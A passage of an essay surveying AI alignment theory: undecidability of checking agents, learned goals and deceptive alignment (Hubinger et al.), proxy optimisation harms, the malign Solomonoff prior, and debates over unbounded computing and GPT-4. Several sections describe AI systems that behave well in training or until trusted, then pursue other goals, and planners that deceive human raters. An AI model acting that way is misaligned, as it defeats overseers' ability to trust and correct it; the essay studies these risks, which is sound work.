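Requirement four is easy to meet if every successor inherits the same five utilities. If somebody tampers with an agent, people would want to check how it will now behave. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof builds an agent that runs some other program and breaks the rules only if that program halts, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem. A larger finite computer doesn't help. A hypercomputer could check ordinary agents, but Nayebi extends the result to agents that can consult such a machine themselves. This limit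 applies to checking arbitrary agents, and designers can still build one whose behaviour they can prove safe.

Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is possible, and Nayebi argues that it can be done in a practical amount of time without revealing its program. In general, a practical number of test runs cannot distinguish a zero chance of misbehaviour from a one-in-a-trillion chance. Unlimited computing power would help, because a big enough computer could work through every possible run.

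Nayebi considers the remaining work, estimating the five utilities accurately, an ordinary machine-learning problem. He suggests measuring truthfulness by comparing statements with retrieved facts, and says that current measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) but need richer data for agents that run for hours. Some of this work may be less ordinary than he suggests, because scoring whether the off switch still works requires the machine to connect "off switch" to the right thing in its model of the world. A switch that only looks intact on camera poses the same problem as the fake diamond in ARC's vault.

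## Problems that change form or grow worse with more computing

Some problems fit neither of Soares's classes, because more computing power turns them into different problems or makes them worse. One arises in Solomonoff's method, which seemed to have solved the problem of prediction.

### Goals that come from training

In most of the cases above, somebody wrote the machine's goal, or at least a definition of it, but modern AI systems usually get their behaviour from training. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers in a neural network, scores what the network does, and keeps the adjustments that raise the score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the resulting network itself searches through possible plans and picks the best by some internal standard, which is a learned goal. Because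 training selects the network for its behaviour, training can produce any goal that leads to high scores on the training data.

Suppose designers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score in these mazes. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the agent that seeks red things will efficiently navigate to the chair.

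A training method can fail to separate two goals even when the data distinguish them. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the score depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the data show that the score depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that values button presses behaves exactly like one that values light, so a method based only on behaviour cannot select one over the other.

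Not every trained system has a goal in this sense. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful when situations vary a lot, and they illustrate this with a simple model in which training has 1,000 bits to use, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Training can put all the bits into fixed responses, or it can use 600 to build a search procedure that contributes 20 bits in every situation and put the other 400 into fixed responses. With ten kinds of situation, fixed responses alone provide 100 bits for each kind, and the version with search provides 40 + 20 = 60. With a hundred kinds, fixed responses alone provide 10 bits for each, and the version with search provides 4 + 20 = 24.

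More training effort weakens this reason for search, since an unlimited computer could prepare a response to every situation. But a preference for short programs also favours search. Directions through one maze with 10,000 left-or-right turns take up to 10,000 bits, while a program that solves any maze might take 1,000. The obvious way to do machine learning on an unlimited computer is to find the shortest program that fits the data, and Hubinger and colleagues think such a program is more likely to use search. At the other extreme, a table with a separate entry for each situation contains no goal of its own.

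If someone has written down the goal, unlimited computing removes the problem of a trained program pursuing a different one. Shannon's chess machine applies the definition of winning to every line of play, so it needs no trained program to choose its moves. Designers train networks partly because that search takes more computing than they have.

Unlimited computing power also removes one reason for learned goals to be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for training. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes but gave them other goals, such as food and avoiding pain. A child who valued only spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly avoids this calculation, but an agent with unlimited computing power would not need that shortcut.

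Once a system has a wrong goal, more computing can make its behaviour worse. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it mistakenly believes that removing dirt destroys it. If it thinks longer and corrects this mistake, it will stop cleaning. Another system might behave well only because it has not yet found a more complicated plan that suits its goal better.

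Hubinger and colleagues chose to keep this work theoretical, without experimental examples, because they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser to test for.

### What finite data leave open

The hand-written search only helps if designers can give it a goal. If they can't write one, they could train a model to predict the score and have the search maximise its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues note that this avoids some ways of learning the wrong goal, but that the data still don't determine what the model predicts in unfamiliar situations. The learned score can therefore be wrong in those situations even though the planner is hand-written.

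Suppose that a machine will face 100 yes-or-no questions, and people have supplied the right answers to 80. Every combination of answers to the other 20 gives a policy that matches those 80 answers, so 2^20 = 1,048,576 policies fit equally well. An unlimited computer can list them all but cannot determine from the 80 answers which one is right. Each further answer from people halves the number of policies, so they must answer all 20 remaining questions to narrow it to one.

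Among rules that fit the data equally well, the universal prior would favour those with shorter programs. Solomonoff's bound limits the number of mistakes, but not how serious each one is. If the rule "go to red things" is shorter than "go to doors", the system will make a mistake at the first blue door. In a maze this wastes a few seconds, but a system deciding whether to shut down a city's water supply may have no chance to learn from its mistake.

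A machine could instead ask a person whenever the data don't determine the answer. In 2016 MIRI's *New paper* announced a research agenda that included this problem, called inductive ambiguity identification. With unlimited computing power, the machine could compare all the policies that fit the data and ask when their answers differ. But of the 1,048,576 policies above, exactly half output yes in any given unseen situation, so the machine would ask every time. To be useful, it has to ignore policies that are too strange to take seriously, and somebody has to decide where to set that limit.

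A related proposal on MIRI's list is that a machine should err in a safe direction. If a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and isn't sure whether cats are food, it should assume they are not. This requires a judgement about which error is safer. A bigger computer would identify the uncertain cases exactly but would not supply that judgement.

### Testing every input

Someone worried that a trained system will do something unexpected could use an unlimited computer to run it on every possible input. A model that takes 1,000-bit inputs has about 10^301 of them, and running them all would give a complete table of its behaviour. For a system with memory, each input would be a whole history up to some fixed length.

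This would make it impossible to hide bad behaviour in the table. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that acts well during training because it has worked out that doing so serves another goal. It might change its behaviour when it concludes that training is over. But the table would also contain the inputs that lead it to this conclusion, with its response to each. The guarantee holds as long as the program stays fixed and its inputs stay within the length tested.

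Someone still has to specify which responses are acceptable. This is easy for the maze agent, because a short program can check whether the agent reached the door, and the computer can run that check on every maze. The red-seeking agent would fail the check. But designers who can write such a check do not need a trained agent, because they can have the computer search directly for routes to the door. They would need one for tasks where nobody can write the check, and then a person would have to judge 10^301 responses.

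The computer could simulate the person to do the judging. If she wrongly approved one response in a trillion, the table would contain about 10^289 wrong approvals, most of them for inputs that never occur. The larger danger comes from using her approval to choose the system. If the computer searched all possible models for those she approves throughout, then picked the one that scores highest by some other measure, it would favour models that gain from her mistakes.

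A table of inputs and outputs doesn't capture everything that makes a response right, because a real diamond and a good fake can produce the same camera image.

Exhaustive testing can be useful even without a complete account of what people want. It could show that a model never prints a particular password, or that a fast model agrees with a slower program that people already trust on every input. For learned goals in general, exhaustive testing changes the problem from finding out what the system will do to stating what it should do.

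### Leaving out something people value

People may also write a goal that is correct but incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when maximising such a goal does harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses up limited resources. A machine maximises a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

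Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value to people is the sum of the four, and the limit is that their squares add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

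| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the value rise together. After the second row, every further gain in the proxy makes people worse off, and the last 1% lowers the value by nearly two units. A weak optimiser might happen to stop near the best point, but a strong one will go past it.

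Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains the zeros in the last row. If maximising the proxy leads to a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem says when it is one. Write U(s) for the value of a state s to people and C(s) ≤ 0 for the condition that the state is possible. Both functions must be continuous and increase with every attribute. The theorem concerns the sets

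$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

and requires each of them, for every number u, to be closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Now choose any u, however low, and any continuous, increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully maximising the proxy will bring the value to people down to u or below. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, some proxy can rise as far as possible while the value to people keeps returning to an acceptable level.

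Suppose a site's clicks and trust can add up to at most 10, and either can be negative. A level of *s* in either one does harm of 2^−s, so each unit lost doubles the harm from that attribute. With both at 5, the total harm is 1/16. If the machine pushes clicks to 20, trust falls to −10 and the harm is about 1,024. With clicks at 30, it is about a million. But if people value the sum of clicks and trust, each extra click makes up for the lost trust, and the total stays at 10 however far the machine goes. The disaster depends on an omitted attribute mattering more as it becomes scarce, which seems true of many things people value, such as clean water.

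The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. An omitted attribute would be safe if it used nothing the machine could put toward its score. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that, within the model, the result holds whatever optimisation algorithm the machine uses. More computing makes this problem worse because it brings the machine closer to the proxy's maximum.

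They consider two remedies. The machine could keep everything outside its proxy constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. It would have to identify everything the proxy leaves out. Holding these things constant can also prevent improvement. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, the website in the table cannot improve at all.

The second remedy is for people to revise the proxy as the world changes. At each stage they choose the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. In the first row, these are revenue and engagement, which add seven times as much as the others. In the second row all four are equal, so people stop the machine and keep the gain from 16 to 20. The guarantee requires a machine that wastes nothing, because a wasteful one could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny rise in revenue. People must also be able to change the proxy, and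 the machine must move slowly compared with the time they take to react. If they check once a week, they can stop the site near the best point when it takes a year to go from the first row to the last, but not when it takes an hour.

Combining the remedies works better in theory. People let the machine trade off only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and keep everything else fixed. The website would first balance revenue against diversity, reaching 5 for each, and then do the same with engagement and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such steps lead to the best possible state. But somebody has to know at every step which attributes matter most, including those that nobody could measure in the first place.

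One proposal on MIRI's 2016 list is mild optimisation, which means building a system that stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well. In the table, people are best off at 71% of the highest possible proxy score, and at 99% they are no better off than at the start. The proxy alone doesn't show this, so people would have to decide where the system should stop.

### Agents inside the predictor

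Some of the programs in Solomonoff's weighted vote run whole universes, and some of the universes may contain intelligent life. In 2016 Christiano argued that the inhabitants could take control of the vote, developing a worry he had raised about simulations in 2011. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument more fully. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A short program can run a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Xu estimates that a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, might need 16 bytes. That is 6 for the rules, 8 for the starting pattern and 2 for where to read the output. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.
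2. Some inhabitants find out that their universe has simple laws, and realise that it therefore carries weight in predictions that others make with the universal prior.
3. Some of them want to influence other universes. They run simulations to learn who uses such predictions for important decisions.
4. They arrange the part of their own world that serves as the program's output, so that it matches the data the predictor sees.
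5. When an important decision comes, they output a false prediction that serves their aims.

Until the last step, the inhabitants' program predicts as well as an honest one, so no evidence before then can distinguish them. The outcome depends on which program is shorter. Suppose the honest program needs 600 bits for our physics and 400 to find one particular camera in the universe. The inhabitants' program needs 500 bits for its physics and 450 to specify its output and the decision-maker its inhabitants have chosen to imitate. It is 50 bits shorter, so it starts with about 10^15 times as much weight. If specifying its output took 100 more bits, the honest program would be 50 bits shorter and would have that advantage instead.

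Xu argues that the inhabitants need fewer bits than an honest program for part of their description. An honest program has to single out our camera from everything in the universe, most of which is dust and the insides of stars. The inhabitants only care about places where somebody makes an important decision using a version of the prior that favours them. Xu guesses that this concentrates their efforts by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which shortens their description by 30 to 40 bits. These are guesses about civilisations nobody has observed, and the argument depends on differences of this size.

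Solomonoff's bound still holds, but an advantage of 50 bits allows up to 50 wrong votes, and the inhabitants can choose when to use them. If one prediction decides what goal to give a powerful machine, a single wrong vote is enough to give it the wrong goal. Christiano's 2012 proposal to define a goal through a simulated volunteer would be vulnerable to this.

In reply to an obvious objection to the argument, Xu says that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because nobody writes the cheating into the program. It follows from the inhabitants' plans, as human history follows from the laws of physics without being listed in them.

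Another objection is that the inhabitants cannot know which part of their world serves as output. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* points out that the instructions for running a world are separate from the instructions for writing the output. If there are 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, the inhabitants face about 10^38 combinations and have no evidence about which is real. Christiano replies in the discussion that they don't need to find the right one, because they can put the same message in many places at once, such as giant patterns of matter and unusually energetic particle collisions. An honest program also needs a rule for reading its output, and the rule for our world would have to pick out a camera that nobody designed to be easy to find. He concedes that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier, in a universe with less going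 on.

The inhabitants might also have better uses for their resources. Christiano suggests that they could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would mean a penalty of about 7 bits. The *Response* objects that sensible agents don't choose at random to pursue a plan they consider a poor bet. If many civilisations with opposing aims tried to influence the same decision, their efforts might also cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe may outweigh the others, or that the civilisations may bargain. Each reply is possible, but the argument needs all of them to hold at once.

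Cole Wyeth first rejected the malign prior argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior does not assume that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so data from a sensor attached to a computer look like a strange coincidence, which a hypothesis about simulators can help explain. Among the many conditions he still lists, the simulators' universe must produce life quickly from simple laws, and its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care very much about universes they will never visit. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

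If the argument works, more computing creates the problem. A program's weight in the universal prior doesn't depend on how long it runs, so a program that simulates billions of years of history before printing its first bit loses no weight. A strict time limit would exclude such programs, but as a commenter on Wyeth's post points out, it would usually exclude accurate simulations of our own universe too. Another option is to penalize programs by the logarithm of their running time, so that one that ran for 10^50 steps would lose about 166 bits. Xu thinks this might help, but a universe with very fast inhabitants could still dominate. He also considers choosing the universal machine at random, using details of our history that would take a lot of computing to simulate, so that nobody elsewhere could tell which version of the prior to target.

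The problem may not be limited to Solomonoff's method. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about the prior. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, considers three ingredients sufficient: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the machine's own inputs, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisation would simulate the machine. A commenter replied that no argument about simulators would persuade him to stab his family, because people's motives attach to their immediate surroundings. He suggested building a machine that stops and asks when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that a machine that stopped at every small doubt would never do anything, while one that ignored small doubts could also ignore the true explanation of its data,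 because the simulators' explanation might seem astronomically more likely.

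## Whether failure with unlimited computing shows anything about real machines

No real computer can run Solomonoff's method, so the civilisations that might take over its vote may never matter in practice. A sceptic could say the same of any result about unlimited computers, since people build AI on limited ones. Soares's question is useful only if some argument connects the two. The simplest one goes like this:

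1. Any program that runs on a real computer also runs on an unlimited one.
2. So anyone who knew how to write an aligned program for a real computer would also know how to write one for an unlimited computer.
3. Nobody knows how to write one for an unlimited computer.
4. So nobody knows how to write one for a real computer.

Soares himself argues more cautiously in MIRI's post that someone who can't say how they would write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter "probably" isn't ready to design a practical program.

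The argument works in one direction only, since solving a problem with unlimited computing doesn't provide a solution for real machines. Shannon's search completely solved chess for an unlimited computer, but a practical program that could beat the world champion was still decades away. The argument also concerns what people know at a given time, which may be a poor guide to how hard the task is. Poe didn't know how a machine could play chess, but the method turned out to be short. MIRI's team was also tiny, so its failure to find a program was weak evidence that the task was very difficult.

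### Whether research should start there

Someone could accept all four steps and still work only on practical systems. If they succeeded, their program would also count as a solution for the unlimited computer. Soares therefore needed separate reasons for starting with the unlimited case.

He wanted concepts that would apply to any design. He noted that DeepMind was not trying to build AIXI, but its founders had named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which helped develop the theory of agents like it, as one of four signs that the time was right to work on general AI. He also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. All of these examples are successes, so they don't show how often such efforts fail.

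His other reason was that trial and error can mislead. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would. It used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this. Soares concluded that designers of very capable systems need to understand how the search works as well as test it. The example supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that studying unlimited computers is the way to gain that understanding.

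MIRI also limited its list to problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. These rules are sensible for a small institute, but they make the list a poor sample of the difficulties of alignment.

### Writing a program and training one

Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI builds its model of the world. He expected her to explain how to set the system up and then walk him through its discovery of general relativity. In the discussion under MIRI's post, he acknowledged that someone might instead expect her to say it was just a big neural network she had trained for a long time. Jacob Cannell expected her to describe neural networks and to know in some detail what their circuits were doing.

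The first step of the argument also applies to training, because a trained network and the procedure that trained it are both programs that an unlimited computer could run, given the same data. But training makes it less clear what "knowing how to write" an aligned program means. If it means being able to produce one, people might already have a training method that works without being able to show that it does, and failing to work out an aligned program on paper would not rule this out. If it means being able to explain why the program is aligned, the third step is much easier to defend, but the conclusion is then only that nobody could explain why an aligned program is aligned. Somebody could still have such a program.

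The weaker conclusion still matters, because people have to decide whether to switch the system on. David Krueger pointed out in the same discussion that researchers understand their training methods fairly well but not the networks these methods produce, and that safety depends on the networks.

The two computers also need the same access to the world. A program that asks its owner a question every morning works in an office but not in a sealed room, no matter how fast the computer is. Soares's puzzle allows for this, since his Jupiter-sized computer has an internet connection, robotic factories and laboratories. If researchers study an unlimited computer without any of these, they may fail at a task that a real project would not face because it has users and data.

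### The same program on a faster computer

A program that is safe on a small computer may be dangerous on a large one. Suppose a planner draws plans at random for an hour and proposes the one that a person would rate highest. Suppose also that one plan in a billion would get the top rating by deceiving that person. A larger computer can draw more plans in the hour, so it is more likely to find a deceptive one and propose it.

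| Speed of the computer | Plans considered | Chance of finding a deceptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 10 times faster | 10 million | 1% |
| 100 times faster | 100 million | 10% |
| 10,000 times faster | 10 billion | More than 99.99% |

The second step of the argument seems to fail here, because someone could know how to write a program that is almost always safe on the original computer without knowing how to write one for an unlimited computer. The argument works again if the planner stops after a million plans instead of after an hour, because it then behaves the same way on every computer and only finishes sooner on a fast one. However, this program solves the unlimited case only by leaving nearly all of the computing power unused.

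A limit like this would be hard to keep, since hardware improves and a planner that considers more plans is usually more useful. Cannell suggested testing safety long before a system is superintelligent. Developers could start with a population of a hundred childlike AIs and copy the safest designs as the population grew larger and more intelligent. Another commenter, whose reply Soares endorsed, objected that this requires a way to show that a safety guarantee for a weak system still holds when it gets more resources. The commenter hoped for designs that become less certain of their values as their resources grow, and so act more cautiously until they receive more training, with a proven bound on how fast this happens.

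Cannell answered that such theory would need a lot of experimental data, and that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either. The table partly supports him. The risk rises steadily, so developers who ran a thousand tests at each speed would see the trend well before deception became nearly certain. But they would have to recognise the deceptive plans, which by assumption fool the person who rates them. Krueger also worried about systems that behave well only until people trust them.

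### A harder task than anyone needs

Making as much diamond as possible is an extreme goal. Factories already make diamond with software-controlled presses, and that software would work just as well on a vastly more powerful computer. If a program counts as aligned when it does a narrow job by a fixed method, people know how to write many aligned programs. The third step is plausible only for machines that make their own plans in the open world.

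Even for those machines, failure with unlimited computing shows something only if the task is the same on both computers. Suppose somebody wants a machine to make one kilogram of diamond by Friday without harming anyone. If we can't write a program that fills the universe with diamond, it doesn't follow that we can't write one for this smaller task. The smaller task avoids some of the dangers of maximising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage came from pushing a proxy close to its maximum, and a machine that has to make only a kilogram can stop long before that.

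It is also still difficult to make the machine aim at diamond rather than a picture of diamond, and to make it identify which side effects people would count as harm.

MIRI itself gave more attention to this kind of problem after 2015. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas with two aims, to specify the right objective and to prevent unintended harm even when the objective doesn't quite match what the designers intended. By 2017, MIRI's plan for a good outcome relied on a system with only the capabilities needed for a small set of science and engineering tasks, and left the question of what humanity ultimately wants for later.

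### Leaving the computing unused

Cannell also suggested that vast computing power might make the problem harder. Such a machine would naturally extend its model of the world far into the future. If each year could go in ten ways, a century would have 10^100 possible histories, and the machine's utility function would have to make sense for all of them. He proposed starting with a small model and extending it together with the goal. He argued that children must do something like this, because DNA has no room for an adult's values and an infant's brain could not use them without an adult's model of the world.

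Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can "just... not use it", so the extra power can't make the problem harder. He agreed that an algorithm for modelling the world from the inside can't extrapolate without limit.

This is a good reply to the claim that the extra power could remove a solution, because if Cannell's small model works on a real computer, it also works on a bigger one. But Cannell explained that he had meant the difficulty of thinking of the right algorithm. His example was simulating an infinite universe. Some video games handle enormous worlds with methods whose running time doesn't depend on the size of the world. A bigger computer doesn't help anyone find such a method, and someone who assumes unlimited computing has little reason to look for it.

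Kaj Sotala put the objection more generally, saying that the assumption might direct researchers' attention to the wrong parts of the search space. His example was the question of what happens when carbon disappears from an agent's one true model. Another commenter thought that agents with no fixed limit on time and memory run into paradoxes when they reason about each other, and that researchers should assume strict limits from the start. (Fixed limits do not remove every such difficulty, since two limited agents can't both simulate each other in full.)

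Soares's reply doesn't answer this objection, because leaving computing power unused doesn't help a researcher who is studying the wrong question. The objection is more serious for some problems than for others. A fake diamond can fool a small machine as easily as a large one, and the woman with the cake is as hard to interpret on a laptop as on an unlimited computer. But the problem of malign civilisations in Solomonoff's vote requires a predictor that can consider whole universes.

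### Limits as part of the theory

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI has supported, also starts from AIXI but wants limits on computing and data in the theory from the beginning. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that alignment needs a general mathematical theory of agents, because without one it is hard to know whether experimental results will still hold for larger systems or different designs. She compares alignment to designing engines, which is much easier for someone who knows what heat, work and entropy are, even if they never do the calculations.

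Capping AIXI's programs is not enough for her purpose, because the resulting agent is usually still far too slow. Researchers know polynomial-time methods that come close to the best possible behaviour in some families of worlds, but those worlds are too simple to describe ours and contain no irreversible mistakes. Once irreversible mistakes are possible, even approximately optimal behaviour is NP-hard to compute, so computer scientists expect no polynomial-time method to exist.

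Kosoy also wants a guarantee for whichever world the agent is in, since good average performance over many imaginary worlds doesn't ensure good performance in the real one. Such a guarantee would specify how much data the agent needs. For a machine meant to learn human values, it would show whether the machine could learn them in a practical amount of time.

One of her examples shows why this is separate from computing power. An agent earns a reward only after typing the right password, and it learns from a wrong attempt only that the attempt was wrong. If the password is 40 binary digits long, a Solomonoff predictor that watched somebody type it repeatedly would make at most about 40 mistakes. The agent has to guess the password, which takes about 550 billion attempts on average, however powerful its computer is.

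An agent with limited computing also needs a theory of how to learn when all its hypotheses are wrong, a problem that brute force seemed to solve. Solomonoff's bound holds when the true source is one of the predictor's hypotheses. A limited agent can consider only worlds that it can simulate, and it cannot simulate the real world, which contains other agents as complicated as itself. AIXI has a milder version of this problem, because its hypotheses exclude other AIXIs. A researcher who asked only what remains unsolved with unlimited computing could easily underestimate this problem.

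Kosoy's answer, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe the world only in part. Each one allows a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, apply this to a repeated game. In each round the learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees the outcome. Write V* for the highest average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, and r_t for the learner's reward in round *t*. The learner's regret after T rounds is

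$$R_T = T\,V^{*}-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Suppose an adversary can set the average reward of action A anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and that of action B anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, so V* is 0.5. The learner doesn't know these ranges at the start, but in the long run it should average at least about 0.5. It does not have to match the 0.9 that A might have given.

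In a simple version of their method, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible. If the region contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action first. Otherwise, it picks the action whose worst outcome in the region is best. It repeats the chosen action many times to average out the noise, and enlarges the region if the average falls outside it. It never has to learn about outcomes the adversary could have chosen but didn't. The regret of this version grows in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

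The main theorem improves this to √T with a polynomial-time learner, for games in which the rewards and the limits on the adversary follow linear equations and meet a few further conditions. If the constants were 1, the learner would lose at most about 1,000 units of reward over a million rounds (0.001 per round), compared with 10,000 units for the simple version. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. An earlier result of Kosoy's reached this rate for a wider class of games, but without a bound on the computing required. For Kosoy, part of its main significance was that it made the viability of infra-Bayesianism more certain.

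Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of their game are NP-hard, and they call their work "a small step" towards alignment, which seems right. In their game a bad round does no lasting harm, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. Polynomial time is also a loose standard, since a method that takes n^10 steps needs 10^30 steps when n is 1,000. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers richer problems, in which the situation changes from step to step and a hypothesis may predict the results of only one recommended action in each situation.

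Kosoy's agenda changes the starting assumptions more than the list of problems. It still covers goals that refer to things the agent can't observe, and how an agent should reason about a world in which it has no privileged place. Neither problem comes from a lack of computing power. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, and she said most of the work still lay ahead.

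### What MIRI's programme produced

MIRI's research produced precise problems, including the Löbian obstacle and the shutdown problem, and some partial answers, including reflective oracles. Logical induction, which a large enough computer could run, came closest to what Soares had asked for. Other researchers, such as Nayebi, have built on this work, but nobody has written the diamond program, even for an unlimited computer.

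In 2022 a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI reported that the two felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. Neither of them had reviewed the colleague's comment. The colleague said the work had produced results, but too slowly for the time they thought was left before general AI. Some MIRI researchers were continuing the older projects. The colleague still considered alignment work the most useful thing the world could be doing, and hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches.

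MIRI then turned to public outreach and policy. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said it did so because its leaders believed there was no time to develop the theory. She disagreed, because she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away. She also argued that slowing AI down through policy only gives more time, and that developing the theory is the best way to use it.

This change of priorities counts against the claim that research should start with the unlimited case, at least for anyone who expects general AI soon. In 2015 Soares had defended that claim by pointing out that people are good at developing theoretical foundations decades before they are needed. The change doesn't weaken the four-step argument, because MIRI's leaders still believed that nobody knew how to build an aligned machine.

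## Whether trained models and automated research can solve what computing alone cannot

Developers train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing and then on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the problems that computing alone cannot solve come mostly from missing information, training on this information from people might solve some of them. Researchers have also begun to use trained models to do alignment research, which might help with the rest.

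### Asking a model what is good

In a 2023 forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made the problem of stating human values look easier than MIRI had claimed. In his view, solving this problem means having an explicit function that scores any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether a described outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. The model also tended to do what people meant rather than what they literally typed. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to being an adequate function, which programmers could in principle connect to a planner.

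MIRI's older examples seemed to predict otherwise. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to get farther from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron.

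Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He meant that it would be hard to get this content into the machine's preferences. He thought that having it among the machine's predictions helps about as much as smooth ball bearings help in building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that MIRI never expected machines to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argued that people can access GPT-4's understanding of values because it answers when asked, whereas another machine with that understanding might lie or stay silent.

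Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, asked what this access adds, since a machine could already put its questions to a person. In the discussion under Barnett's post, one participant noted that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve much of alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a planner might compare a million plans and nobody will answer a million phone calls, but a planner that compares more plans also finds more on which the model and people disagree. Soares said the hard part was always finding concepts that are still worth pursuing when something powerful optimises for them, rather than knowing that you should call for help when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre.

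The two sides never agreed on what MIRI had originally meant. Barnett quoted an Arbital entry on the need for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. According to the entry, this would probably solve "the whole problem". The quotation suggests that MIRI once considered such a function important. It also shows a gap in Barnett's argument, because GPT-4 judges descriptions in words. Something like the reporter in ARC's vault still has to produce accurate descriptions from the planner's model of the world, and a better judge of values doesn't make that easier.

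John Wentworth made a similar distinction with the toy example of a machine that simulates the physics of the universe on a hypercomputer. The machine could predict what anyone would say about any outcome, but it would still need a way to find in the simulations what people value, and to act on it.

Participants also disagreed about how much is lost when values exist only in text. David Krueger argued that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more opportunities to exploit any difference between its values and ours. Another participant doubted that the difference between text and everything else is that large, at least for human values.

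Despite the argument about history, Soares's best guess was that an indirect definition of the goal, like Christiano's simulated volunteer, is the right way to handle the difficulty of describing goodness to a computer. He estimated that choosing what to aim for is less than a fifth of the alignment problem. But he warned against replacing the volunteer with a language model's picture of a person, because small flaws in how the model reflects could grow into large differences in its conclusions. He also proposed a test in which researchers would train a model only on data up to 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with something like indirect normativity. He didn't expect the next generation of models to pass.

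GPT-4's success does suggest that ordinary data can supply more of human values, and with less effort, than MIRI's examples implied.

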